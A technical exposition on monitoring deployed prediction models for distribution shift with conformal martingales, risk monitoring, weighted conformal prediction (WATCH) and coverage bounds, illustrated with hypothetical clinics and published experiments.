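A change that leaves the average p-value at 0.5 can still be harmful. Hallberg Szabadváry simulated such a change by drawing p-values from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.3, which clusters them near 0 and 1. The Simple Jumper lost money on these p-values, while the capital from bets of degree two grew exponentially. Under this distribution, about 28% of p-values are 0.1 or lower, so prediction sets with a 90% target would contain the true label only about 72% of the time, and the Simple Jumper would raise no alarm.

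Bets of degree two are not better in general, though. When Hallberg Szabadváry put all the red wines before the white ones, the Simple Jumper's wealth ended at about 10³⁹, while the wealth from bets of degree two alone ended at 10¹⁰. MAPIE recommends using several complementary tests for this reason.

Combining bets can delay detection if the change comes late. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example with two accounts that start with equal stakes. One bets heavily on high p-values and the other lightly on low ones. While nothing changes, the first typically loses 4% per case and the second 1%. After 1,000 normal cases, practically all the remaining money is in the second account. If the p-values then rise, the total wealth keeps falling for about another 340 cases, even without contamination of the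 comparison pool, because so little of the money is bet on high p-values.

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts don't solve this, because they compare the total wealth at different times. The Simple Jumper limits the problem by moving some money between its accounts before each case. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas instead start a new pair of accounts at every point where the change could have happened, each with new money.

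### Conformal blindness

A test cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of the scores exactly the same, however well it bets. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the best achievable detection delay for a late change is about ln(γ)/D. Here γ is the required average time to a false alarm, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence each case after the change provides on average. Reducing a case to a score can never raise D but can lower it, to zero if the distribution of the scores does not change. In the clinic where the share of ill patients rises from 10% to 30%, D is 0.154 for the true labels and 0.021 for the misses of the prediction sets. With γ = 24,000, the best delay is about 66 patients with the labels and 480 with the misses.

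In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) shows that this can happen even when the data change enormously. He simulated two normally distributed variables, X and Y, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and predicted Y from X. He used the true probability density of Y given X as the score, the best possible score for prediction. Given X = x, Y is normally distributed around 0.5x with a standard deviation of 0.87, so the score depends only on the distance between y and 0.5x.

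Now suppose the two means change but the standard deviations and the correlation do not. The scores keep the same distribution if

change in mean of Y = ρ × (σ_Y / σ_X) × change in mean of X,

where ρ is the correlation and σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations. In this example, the mean of Y has to move half as far as the mean of X.

Hallberg Szabadváry generated 10,000 cases with the means of X and Y at 0, followed by 10,000 cases with new means. In the first experiment, the means moved to (2, 2). The condition requires Y to have a mean of 1 when X has a mean of 2, so the predictions were too low by 1 on average, and the coverage of 90% intervals would drop to about 69%. The Simple Jumper's wealth rose above 10²⁵⁵. In the second experiment, the means moved to (20, 10), which satisfies the condition. The old and new cases formed two completely separate clouds of points, but the p-values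 stayed uniform and the Simple Jumper's wealth declined. Because the p-values stayed uniform, no martingale that bets on them could have detected the change.

Betting directly on the data instead of the p-values also fails, as Ramdas and colleagues prove for coin flips. A tester who wants protection against false alarms under every exchangeable distribution may never make a bet with a positive expected gain under any of them. Whatever the flips so far, they could have come from a coin that almost always lands heads or from one that almost always lands tails, so neither outcome may pay out more than the stake, and the tester's wealth can never grow. Conformal tests avoid this because the tester knows only the p-values when betting, but the p-values contain less information than the data.

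Hallberg Szabadváry responds to the worry about missed changes by arguing that the prediction sets stay valid for the same reason that the test fails. The move to (20, 10) is a covariate shift, so the relation between X and Y hasn't changed. The intervals still contain the true value 90% of the time and are no wider than before.

The reply depends on the model still being correct at x = 20. The true density is correct there by definition, but a model trained on values near 0 would probably make larger errors. Those errors would change the scores, and a test could detect the change. Changes that a test cannot detect at all may therefore be rare in practice, but Hallberg Szabadváry leaves open which scores allow them. He also warns that an adversary who knows the score could construct such a change.

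### The same overall coverage for different patients

The reply also concerns only average coverage. Suppose a clinic treats two equally common groups of patients, A and B, who arrive in random order. The model is more accurate for group A, so group A has lower scores and higher coverage. Then the two groups swap score distributions.

| | Coverage before | Coverage after | Misses per 1,000 patients before | Misses per 1,000 patients after |
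|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 99% | 81% | 5 | 95 |
| Group B | 81% | 99% | 95 | 5 |
| All patients | 90% | 90% | 100 | 100 |

The pooled scores of all patients have the same distribution as before, so a test on them is no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had changed. Overall coverage is still 90%, so measuring it wouldn't reveal the problem either. But the error rate for patients in group A has risen from 1% to 19%. If group A consists of emergency patients, for whom a wrong diagnosis is more dangerous, the change is harmful.

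Testing the inputs or the model's outputs can't detect a pure concept shift, however large, because the distributions of both stay the same. For example, if a two-label classifier's prediction sets each contain one label and are right 90% of the time, reversing the meanings of the labels would reduce coverage to 10%, but an input test at the 5% level would still raise an alarm at most 5% of the time.

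### More scores and more tests

With true labels, the clinic can detect the swap by testing each group separately. Comparing the misses in group A before and after the change requires 43 patients from that group in each period for 80% power, according to the sample-size formula used for label shift. If the clinic tests both groups and applies Bonferroni's correction, the number rises to 52. The increase is small, but the clinic has to decide in advance which groups to check.

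For the Gaussian example, Hallberg Szabadváry suggests adding a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a case is from the old mean, adjusted for the standard deviations and the correlation. Only about 1% of the old cases have a distance above 3, while the point (20, 10) has a distance of 20. He reports that a weighted average of this score and the original one detects the change. The combined score may still miss other changes, because very different cases can have the same average.

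Alternatively, the clinic can run a separate martingale for each score. With two martingales and an overall false alarm probability of 5%, Bonferroni's correction raises the threshold for each from 20 to 40. If the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.043 per case, as in the earlier example of a moderate change, the delay before an alarm increases from about 70 cases to about 86. Separate martingales also show which score has changed, and this can help the clinic find the cause.

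Averaging the two wealths and keeping the threshold at 20 is safe if both martingales bet on the same p-values. With two different scores, the average can lose its guarantee, because a bet that is fair to someone who knows only one series of p-values may not be fair to someone who knows both. Hallberg Szabadváry also mentions tests of the joint distribution of the p-values, which could be more powerful but are harder to construct.

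A score that depends on the inputs will also trigger alarms for real changes that don't reduce coverage. Still, adding such a score seems worthwhile where missing a change would have serious consequences, as long as the clinic treats an alarm as a reason to investigate.

### False alarms from dependent data

The limit on false alarms holds only if the data are exchangeable until the distribution shifts. Many stable processes produce data that aren't exchangeable, because observations close together in time resemble each other. A test may then correctly reject exchangeability even though the distribution hasn't changed, which is a false alarm for a clinic that uses the test to detect shifts.

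Suppose the calibration data contain 100 blood values from ten patients, each measured ten times, and the new data contain 100 values from ten other patients. In the extreme case, all ten values from a patient are identical. A permutation test that shuffles individual values then treats each group as 100 independent observations, although it has only ten. The difference between the group means is typically √10, or about 3.2, times as large as in the shuffled data, so a two-sided test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about 54% of the time. Shuffling whole patients instead brings the rate back to at most 5%.

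Overlapping forecasts can cause the same problem even if the noise in the data is independent. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, study models that forecast the next 96 values of a series at every step. Each score combines the errors of one forecast over all 96 values. Consecutive forecasts share 95 values, so one unusual value affects 96 scores in a row. With independent noise and a correct model, the correlation between scores k steps apart is (96 − k)/96, which is 99% for neighbouring scores and 50% for scores 48 steps apart. A tester who bets on small p-values can therefore win many times because of the same unusual value.

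To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues simulated a process that never changes. In one version, each forecast had its own noise, and in the other, overlapping forecasts shared noise, as they would in reality. They ran the standard martingale, with a growing comparison pool and an alarm threshold of 20, on 60 streams of 20,000 steps each. If the scores are exchangeable, Ville's inequality implies that the test should raise an alarm on at most three of the 60 streams on average.

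| Model | Alarms with fresh noise | Alarms with overlapping forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from the start | 2 to 3 of 60 | 58 to 59 of 60 |
| Still learning from its errors | 1 to 2 of 60 | 54 to 55 of 60 |

The ranges come from three sets of random numbers for breaking ties. The overlap alone turned a test with the promised false alarm rate into one that almost always raises an alarm. Using only every 96th score removes the overlap. Han and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee for the model that is correct from the start. For the learning model, it greatly reduced the number of alarms, but they have no such proof.

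Another experiment tested three pretrained forecasting models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, on five public data streams covering electricity use, road traffic, weather and power transformers. A Kalman filter, which updates its estimates after each observation, used past errors to correct the forecasts, and the martingale was computed from the same errors. The standard martingale rose above 20 in all 180 runs. If the scores had been exchangeable, the expected number of such runs would have been at most nine.

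Real streams can contain real changes, so these 180 alarms do not measure a false alarm rate. But dependence probably explains many of them. When Han and colleagues kept only every 96th score, the share of score sequences that raised an alarm fell from 63% to 3% if the filter received the true values immediately, and from 67% to 4% if it received them with a delay. However, this leaves only about 1% of the scores for detecting a real change.

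On most streams, the filter was not the main source of the dependence. The original models' errors, without any correction, still led to alarms in all 45 runs. When Han and colleagues divided these errors by their recent spread, alarms occurred in 39 of the 45 runs. Users can therefore have the same problem when they monitor a model that never changes.

### Models that adapt to their own errors

But adaptation can also cause false alarms. In another simulation by Han and colleagues, the process was stable and the filter had to learn how large the noise was. The score was the sum of the squared errors, each divided by the estimated variance of the noise. The filter's first estimate was too large, which made the scores too small. After 500 warm-up steps, the average score was still rising from 90 towards its correct value of 96, so most new scores were higher than most earlier ones, which looked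 like drift in the data.

All eleven versions of the system that learned the noise level raised alarms in 60 of 60 runs, while the eight that kept it fixed did so in only one to three. In one of these eight, the fixed estimate was about three times too large, but this did no harm because a constant error doesn't change the ranking of the scores. Extending the warm-up to 2,000 steps eliminated the false alarms in the learning system. On the real streams, all 45 runs still raised alarms even with the noise level fixed.

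Adapting a model can also prevent its monitor from detecting a real change. When Han and colleagues added a lasting change to the streams, the filter adjusted within 96 steps and its errors became small again. A Shiryaev–Roberts-type detector using the filter's errors did not find the change within 960 steps in any of the 45 runs. Using the errors of the original, unadapted model, it found the change in 28 of the 45 runs and raised no alarms in the 45 matching runs without the change. Running an unadapted copy alongside the adapted model therefore gives the monitor a clearer signal, although dependence between the errors still removes the formal guarantee.

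A change may still matter after the filter has adjusted for it. When the filter received the true values only as they would become available in practice, its forecasts were less accurate than the original model's in 29 of 30 comparisons. This result may not apply to adaptive models in general, because Han and colleagues tested only one adaptation method in detail, and another method did better on most streams.

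Automatic responses to an alarm can make forecasts worse. In these experiments, an alarm caused the filter to reset its uncertainty and learn faster for 50 steps. After a brief disturbance in the weather data, this response made the forecasts of two of the three models diverge in every run. The third model's mean squared error ended between 2.57 and 3.06, compared with 0.36 for the same filter without a monitor. Leaving out the reset prevented the divergence and most of the additional error.

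## Does a detected change mean that the prediction sets are wrong?

In another hypothetical clinic, 20% of the patients are old. The prediction sets contain the true label for 70% of the old patients and 95% of the young ones, so overall coverage is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 95% = 90%. The share of old patients then changes, but coverage within each age group stays the same.

| Share of old patients | Coverage | Patients per group needed to detect the change |
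|---|---|---|
| 20% (at calibration) | 90% | – |
| 40% | 85% | 82 |
| 0% | 95% | 35 |

The last column shows how many patients a test of age needs for 80% power, calculated with the sample-size formula used for label shift. The test can detect both changes, but only the influx of old patients lowers coverage. The harmless change is easier to detect. The clinic therefore can't tell from an alarm whether its sets have become less reliable, and a smaller p-value doesn't mean a greater loss of coverage.

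A harmful shift is a change that lowers coverage, or raises another error rate that the user has chosen, by more than a stated tolerance. All other changes are benign. If this clinic tolerates a loss of 2 percentage points, a shift to any share of old patients up to 28% is benign. If it tolerates 5 points, even a shift to 40% is benign. The right tolerance can't be determined from the data, because it depends on how much harm a wrong set does. Whether a shift is harmful also depends on which error rate the user chooses. Coverage for old patients was only 70% from the start, and a clinic that finds this too low should monitor their misses separately.

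Label shifts can be harmless too. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulate two classes of points in a plane. When the classes lie far apart, a fall in the share of one from 70% to 30% raises the original classifier's error rate only from about 2% to 3%, as one can calculate from their set-up. When the classes overlap more, a rise in the share of one from 25% to 75% doubles the error rate from 13% to 26%.

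### Monitoring the error rate itself

If what matters is the error rate, the clinic can test that directly. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas has four steps.

1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1 for each case. For coverage, the loss is 1 if the set omits the true label and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is called the risk.
2. Using old labelled cases that played no part in training or calibration, compute an upper confidence bound on the old risk.
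3. After each new labelled case, compute a lower confidence bound on the current risk. This bound has to hold at all dates at once, so that the clinic can check it as often as it likes.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the risk hasn't risen by more than the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if one of the two bounds is wrong. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The 5% limit doesn't require exchangeability, so the patient population may keep changing as long as the cases are independent and the risk stays within the tolerance.

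The two bounds make the method cautious. In one of the simulations with 1,000 old cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the observed risk. If the clinic has a similar margin, an observed error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, it raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds 17.5%, so it would almost never react to a fall in coverage to 85%. With a tolerance of zero, the lower bound has to exceed 12.5%. If the true error rate is 15%, the clinic would need about 780 new labels for an even chance of an alarm, even with a bound that holds only at a single fixed date, and more with a bound that holds at all dates. The clinic can avoid the uncertainty about the old risk by choosing a fixed limit instead, such as an error rate of 12%.

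When the population may drift, the lower bound applies to the average risk over all cases since monitoring began, so late changes are slow to detect. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 1,000 cases to reach 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore describe a variant that starts a new test at every case and raises an alarm as soon as any test detects a change. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the first false alarm takes at least 1/δ cases on average.

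If only some of the new cases have labels, the labeled ones should be a random sample. For example, if doctors order biopsies only for patients who look ill, the error rate among patients with a biopsy may be quite different from the rate among all patients.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on prediction sets for CIFAR-10 photographs, with a target error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. They added artificial fog at three levels, and only the heaviest was consistently harmful. When they lowered the target error rate to 5%, which made the sets larger, the fog did less harm. How large a change looks also seems to be a poor guide to the harm it does. In a similar experiment with a classifier of handwritten digits, the most harmful alteration was moving the digit within the image, which barely bothers a human reader.

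They also tested whether standard conformal martingales could distinguish harmful from benign shifts. In the simulation with overlapping classes, one class made up 25% of the reference data. Its share in the new data then rose slowly, either from 10% to 45%, which they classed as benign, or from 50% to 85%, which was harmful. The martingales behaved similarly under both shifts. When the share was 75% from the first monitored case, the martingales detected nothing, although the classifier's error rate had doubled. With 100 normal cases before the change, they still missed it in many runs.

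The martingale failed to detect immediate changes because the comparison pool started empty, so if every case came from the new population, the data were exchangeable. Putting a clinic's calibration cases into the pool first reduces this problem. But even then, a martingale measures how much the scores have changed, and its wealth can't be converted into percentage points of lost coverage.

### Using fewer labels

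Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to reduce the number of labels that risk monitoring requires. The second model labels the cases whose true labels are unknown, and a few true labels correct its mistakes. At each step, the estimated risk is

η × (average loss on unlabelled cases, by the second model's labels) + (average loss on labelled cases, by their true labels) − η × (average loss on the same labelled cases, by the second model's labels).

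The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. Suppose η = 1 and the monitored model is wrong in 12% of the unlabelled cases, judging by the second model's labels. In the labelled cases, it is wrong 14% of the time by the true labels and 10% by the second model's. The second model's labels thus understate the error rate by 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 4% = 16%.

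The correction works on average for any second model, so a bad one can make the estimate less precise but can't invalidate the false alarm guarantee. With η = 0, the method uses only the true labels. A larger η reduces the random variation if the two kinds of labels tend to agree, but it also widens the range of possible estimates from [0, 1] to [−η, 1 + η], which widens the confidence bound. The method is faster than ordinary risk monitoring only if the reduction in variation outweighs the effect of the wider range. Zhang and colleagues choose η from earlier data to keep the variation small.

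In the experiments, each step provided one labelled case and 15 unlabelled cases. The table shows roughly when the true average risk exceeded the limit and when each method raised an alarm.

| Monitored model | Limit exceeded at step | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, with growing noise | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Small language model, with harder questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

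The second model shortened the delay by 20% in one case and 12% in the other. For the image classifier, this saved 40 of 800 true labels. A stronger second model, the language model GPT-4.1, helped more, and the alarm on the harder questions came at about step 450. A method that used no new labels raised no alarm on the images within the period tested. Zhang and colleagues allowed a false alarm probability of up to 25%, far more than most clinics would accept. A stricter limit would lengthen all the delays.

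They monitored classification errors and squared errors, but the same formula applies to coverage, because a prediction set's omission of the true label can also be scored as a loss between 0 and 1. The clinic would need a second model to supply the labels, though. If it used its own model's most likely diagnosis as the label, the prediction set would nearly always contain it, so the labels would add no information.

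### Weighting the calibration scores

If the error rate has risen only because the mix of patients has changed, the clinic can correct the sets without retraining the model. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced for covariate shift in 2019, gives more weight to the calibration cases that have become more common. The weight of an input x is

w(x) = (probability of x among new cases) / (probability of x among old cases).

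In the clinic where the share of old patients rises from 20% to 40%, each old patient gets a weight of 40%/20% = 2 and each young patient a weight of 60%/80% = 0.75. Suppose there are 100 calibration cases, 20 old and 80 young. At the original threshold, the sets omit the true label for about six old patients and four young ones, an error rate of about 10%. The weighted total is still 20 × 2 + 80 × 0.75 = 100, but the weighted misses add up to 6 × 2 + 4 × 0.75 = 15. The error rate after the change is therefore about 15%, and the clinic can calculate it before it has any new labels, provided that the relation between input and label has not changed.

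To restore coverage, the clinic raises the threshold until the weight above it is small enough. The new patient's weight also counts, like the "+ 1" in the ordinary formula. If the new patient is old, the total weight is 102, and at most 10.2 of it may be above the threshold. That includes the patient's own 2, which leaves 8.2 for the calibration cases, enough for three old patients and two young ones with a total weight of 7.5. If the clinic instead stops seeing old patients, each old case has weight 0 and each young case has weight 1.25. The misses then have a total weight of only 5, so the clinic can lower the threshold and give its young patients smaller sets with 90% coverage.

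Real inputs consist of many measurements, so the user has to estimate the weights, usually with the domain classifier described earlier. This requires no new labels, but it requires enough calibration cases that resemble the new ones. If the share of old patients rose to 90%, their weight would be 4.5, and the 100 calibration cases would carry about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. A new patient whose weight exceeds 11.1 would get a set with every possible label, because that patient alone would account for more than 10% of the total weight. If the calibration data included no old patients, no weighting could show how the model performs on them.

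For label shift, the weights are ratios of label frequencies. In the first clinic, they were 3 for ill patients and 0.78 for healthy ones. The new patient's label is unknown, so the program uses the weight of the label it is testing. If ten of the 100 calibration patients are ill, each ill patient has 3% of the total weight, and a few unusual ones can noticeably shift the threshold.

Each set of weights corrects only the kind of shift it is designed for. In an influenza wave, a domain classifier will detect a change in the inputs and produce weights for covariate shift, but those weights don't correct for the higher chance that a given cough means influenza. Podkopaev and Ramdas doubt that assuming either covariate shift or label shift is realistic in medicine, where a disease's frequency and its symptoms can change together, for example through mutations or partly effective vaccines.

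### Testing whether the weights are good enough

Even when the sets are weighted, the clinic can't assume that they have the promised coverage. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts conformal martingales to test the weights. A weighted p-value is the share of the total weight that belongs to scores above the new one, with ties broken at random. If the relation between input and label is unchanged and the weights are correct, this p-value is uniformly distributed. Growing wealth from bets on the weighted p-values is evidence that at least one of these conditions is false.

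WATCH runs two martingales side by side.

1. The main martingale uses the scores of the true labels. At first, all cases have equal weight, so it is a standard conformal martingale.
2. A second martingale uses only the inputs. Its score compares each new case with its nearest neighbours.
3. When the input martingale passes a set threshold, the program freezes the calibration data and starts to estimate weights with a classifier. It updates them with every new case.
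4. From then on, both the prediction sets and the main martingale use the weights.

The combination of the two results suggests a diagnosis.

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Suggested diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No change found |
| High | Low | Covariate shift that the weights correct |
| High | High | Covariate shift too severe for the weights |
| Low | High | Concept shift |

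Prinster and colleagues illustrate these cases with a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. Weights can correct a moderate shift towards young adults, because the calibration data contain many young adults. A shift towards patients much older than those in the model's data is too severe to correct this way. A new strain of bacteria that is especially dangerous to children would cause a concept shift, because it would change the risk at a given age.

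The diagnosis is less certain when both martingales are high. A concept shift that coincides with a small change in the inputs produces this pattern, and so does a label shift, because it changes both the inputs and the relation between inputs and labels. When the input martingale is low, it may have too little power to detect a change in the inputs. The main martingale also requires true labels, so the clinic still has to wait for them if it uses WATCH.

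An alarm from the main martingale doesn't necessarily mean that coverage has fallen, either, because the weighted p-values also stop being uniform if coverage rises above its target. In one simulation, Prinster and colleagues estimated the weights with logistic regression, which could not separate the old inputs from the new ones. Coverage rose sharply and the martingale raised an alarm. When they used a neural network instead, the weights were accurate, coverage stayed on target and there was no alarm. The classifier that estimates the weights has few new cases to learn from at first, so a shift can be harmful for a while and become benign once the weights improve.

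### An error in the theorem and a remaining gap

The false alarm guarantee requires each weighted p-value to be independent of the earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues claimed in the first four versions of their paper that this holds for any data distribution, as long as the weights are exactly right. They corrected this claim in the fifth version with a counterexample.

Suppose the first two observations are fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1. If they differ, the third observation repeats the second. If they agree, the third is another fair flip. Each weighted p-value is uniform on its own, but when the second is below 0.5, the third averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A tester who bets with the function 1.5 − p in that case multiplies their wealth by 13/12 on average even though the null hypothesis is true, and so could raise false alarms too often.

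The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which allows a new observation to depend on the values before it but not on their order. The coin example violates this condition because 0 followed by 1 has a different effect from 1 followed by 0. Independent cases always satisfy it, even if their distribution changes at some point, so the correction doesn't affect the use of WATCH for covariate shift.

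The guarantee has another gap. Once the program freezes the calibration data, all later p-values depend on the same cases, so the theorem strictly covers only the first case after weighting begins. Fixed reference data cause the same problem for standard martingales. Prinster and colleagues point out that fresh calibration data for every new case would solve this, as would a calibration set so large that its scores match the true distribution. Few clinics could collect fresh data for every case. The error is probably small with thousands of calibration cases, but it may not be with a hundred.

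### How WATCH performed

To test a benign change, Prinster and colleagues used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, an American survey on health care and its costs with about 33,000 records. They trained on a third of the records and calibrated on another third. The first 500 new cases came from the same population, and the remaining 2,500 came mostly from younger and better-educated people. The coverage of the ordinary sets rose, as in the clinic that stops seeing old patients, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm. With weights, coverage stayed near 90%, the prediction intervals became narrower, and the average wealth over 200 runs stayed below the alarm threshold. Data on bicycle rentals and superconductors gave similar results.

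Prinster and colleagues then tested three levels of brightening on CIFAR-10 photographs. At the mildest level, with more than half of the images unchanged, the standard martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. At the middle level, with 40% unchanged, the weighted martingale grew but raised no alarm. It raised one at the strongest level, with 30% unchanged. Across all kinds of corruption, WATCH raised roughly a third as many unnecessary alarms as the standard method. However, they judged which image changes were harmful by the strength of the corruption rather than by measuring the loss of conformal coverage, so these results are weaker evidence than those from the survey.

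The harmful changes were concept shifts, made by altering the labels in a way that depended on the inputs. The table shows the average number of cases between the change and the alarm over 200 runs. Each method's probability of ever raising a false alarm was limited to 1%.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Standard martingale | Risk monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 115.8 | 114.8 | 536.6 |
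| Bicycle rentals | 190.0 | 192.4 | 602.5 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 169.7 | 802.9 |

Both martingales detected the changes three to five times as fast as risk monitoring, probably because a nonconformity score contains more information than a record of hits and misses. Risk monitoring also has to allow for uncertainty about the old error rate. The weights did not add speed, since the standard martingale was just as fast. Prinster and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, on changes they had designed. They set the tolerance of risk monitoring to zero. This makes it as fast as possible, but the user can no longer choose how much harm to accept, which is the method's main advantage.

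The difference was much smaller when the methods controlled the average time to a false alarm instead. With that average set to at least 20,000 cases, the weighted Shiryaev–Roberts procedure detected the change after 102 cases on the medical data, 156 on bicycle rentals and 143 on superconductors. The version of risk monitoring that starts a new test at every case took 111, 154 and 193. It needed about 82 seconds of computing time per run on the medical data, compared with less than one for the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, but that hardly matters in a clinic with 200 patients a month.

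These results seem to contradict Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, in which martingales missed harmful changes. The main difference is probably the amount of old data. The martingales in the simulations had seen at most 100 normal cases before a sudden change, while those in the medical experiment started with about 11,000 calibration cases. A clinic with only a hundred calibration cases would probably get results closer to those of the simulations.

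### A batch test of the relation between label and input

Hu and Lei (2020) address a similar question for finished batches in *A distribution-free test of covariate shift using conformal prediction*. Their null hypothesis is that labels depend on inputs in the same way in both batches, though the distribution of the inputs may differ. The test requires labels for both batches.

The statistic is a weighted version of the rank-sum test. It compares every old case with every new one and measures how often the new case has the higher score, counting ties as half. Each comparison is weighted by w(x) for the old case. If the relation between input and label is unchanged and the weights are correct, the weighted old cases look like the new ones, and the result should be close to 50%. For large samples, its random variation follows a normal distribution, which gives the p-value.

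Suppose the clinic whose share of old patients has risen to 40% uses a score of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Without weights, it compares an earlier error rate of 10% with a new one of 15%. The expected result is 52.5%, and with enough data an ordinary rank-sum test would reject. Weights of 2 and 0.75 raise the earlier error rate to 15%, so the expected result is 50%. If the new error rate were 25%, the weighted result would be 55%, which would be evidence that something besides the patients' ages had changed.

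In practice, the clinic would use a more informative score. Hu and Lei estimate one with two classifiers that distinguish old cases from new ones, one using the inputs and labels and the other using only the inputs. If the labels help to distinguish the groups even when the inputs are known, the relation between inputs and labels has changed. As with WATCH, wrong weights can also cause a rejection. A result near 50% doesn't establish that the original sets are still valid, since coverage in this example has fallen to 85% although the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed.

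### Choosing a repair

Of the possible responses, reweighting needs only inputs, recalibration needs new labels, and retraining usually needs many more labels. Withholding the sets means that doctors have to decide without them. The table shows which response each finding justifies.

| Finding | Justified response |
|---|---|
| The inputs have changed, and there are no new labels yet | Label a random sample of recent cases and estimate the coverage with weights |
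| The inputs have changed, and new labels support the weights | Reweight |
| Coverage has fallen by more than the tolerance | Withhold the sets until the clinic has recalibrated them |
| The relation of label to input has changed | Recalibrate to restore coverage, and retrain if the sets become too large |
| Some new cases resemble no calibration case | Withhold the sets for those cases |
| Coverage has risen | Reweight or recalibrate for smaller sets, without urgency |

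An alarm from an input test alone seldom justifies withholding the sets or retraining the model. If the weighted calibration data suggest that coverage would fall to 85%, the clinic might use larger sets while it waits for labels. It could also withhold the sets if a missed diagnosis would be very harmful.

Recalibrating on recent cases works for any kind of shift, as long as those cases are exchangeable with the ones that follow. If the population keeps changing, the new calibration data will soon be out of date too. The clinic should also use labels from after the alarm, because an alarm tends to follow a run of scores that are unusually high partly by chance, and a threshold based on that run would be too high.

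Recalibration doesn't make a bad model useful. In the earlier example, where the meanings of a classifier's two labels are reversed, recalibration would restore 90% coverage by putting both labels into most of the sets. Retraining would make the sets small again. But a retrained model produces new scores, so the old threshold no longer applies, and the clinic has to recalibrate with labelled cases that it didn't use for training. If the clinic has only 300 new labels, using 200 for training leaves 100 for calibration, which makes the long-run coverage less certain.

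These repairs can fail on real hospital data, so the clinic should measure coverage on additional new labels before relying on the sets again. A check of 100 patients, like the first clinic's, would often miss a remaining coverage loss of several percentage points, so the clinic should wait for a larger sample if the sets guide important decisions.

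## What does a passed test show?

Suppose a hospital group wants to use one model at many sites and first tests whether a batch of patients from each site is exchangeable with the calibration data. The patient population has shifted at 20% of the sites, and the test has 60% power to detect the shift and a 5% significance level. Out of 100 sites, 20 have a shift, and 8 of those pass the test. Of the other 80, 76 pass. So 8 of the 84 sites that pass, or 9.5%, have a shift.

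How much a pass lowers the probability of a shift depends on the power.

| Power | Share of passing sites that have a shift |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 30% | 15.6% |
| 60% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 2.6% |

At 5% power, sites with and without a shift pass equally often, so a pass doesn't change the probability that a site has a shift. The share of passing sites with a shift also depends on how common shifts were among all the sites tested. If half of the sites had a shift, 30% of those that passed at 60% power would have one.

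A clinic seldom knows this power. The same test can have 90% power against a large rise in the share of ill patients and 5% against a concept shift, so MAPIE warns users not to treat a pass as proof of exchangeability. Power also depends on the number of patients, and a clinic with only ten new patients will pass almost any test. A clinic that reports a pass should therefore report which changes the test would probably have detected.

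### A limit on the loss of coverage

Even a shift that the test missed can lower coverage only by a limited amount. Let q be the threshold from calibration, F(q) the share of old cases whose score is at most q, and G(q) the same share among new cases. These shares are the coverage for old and new cases. The difference between them can't exceed the largest gap between F and G at any score. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, here between the true distributions instead of two samples. Averaged over calibration samples, F(q) is at least 1 − α, so

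coverage of new cases ≥ 1 − α − (largest gap between the old and new score distributions).

The argument requires that all calibration scores come from one distribution and that the new score is independent of them. It works for every kind of shift because a shift can affect coverage only through the scores, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) uses the same bound. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026) prove it in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, along with versions for scores that are dependent or come from different distributions.

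An earlier bound, from *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022), uses the total variation distance between the joint distributions of all the scores before and after the new case is swapped with a calibration case. Coverage can fall by at most the average of these distances over all the calibration cases. The bound holds for any dependence between cases. If the cases are independent, each distance is at most 2d − d², where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of that calibration case and the new case.

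In the clinic where the share of ill patients rises from 10% to 30%, d is 0.2 and 2d − d² is 0.36, so this bound guarantees only about 54% coverage. The simpler inequality from Barber and Tibshirani gives 70%. The score distributions before and after the rise differ by 0.2 times the difference between the distributions for healthy and ill patients. If the shares of healthy and ill patients below a given score never differ by more than 50 percentage points, the largest gap is therefore 0.1 and the bound is 80%. The actual coverage is 83.3%.

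Total variation is larger because it takes in every possible event, while the loss of coverage depends only on events of the form "the score is at most q". Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the clinic rounds the old ones to two decimals but not the new ones. The total variation distance is then 1, its maximum, because the new scores almost never have exactly two decimals. The largest gap is only 0.005, so coverage can fall by at most half a percentage point. Paul and Kuchibhotla use a similar example to show that the total variation bound can be useless when the actual loss of coverage is close to zero.

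The largest gap is also easier to estimate than total variation distance. Two samples of continuous scores share no values, so their observed total variation distance is always 1, even when both come from the same distribution.

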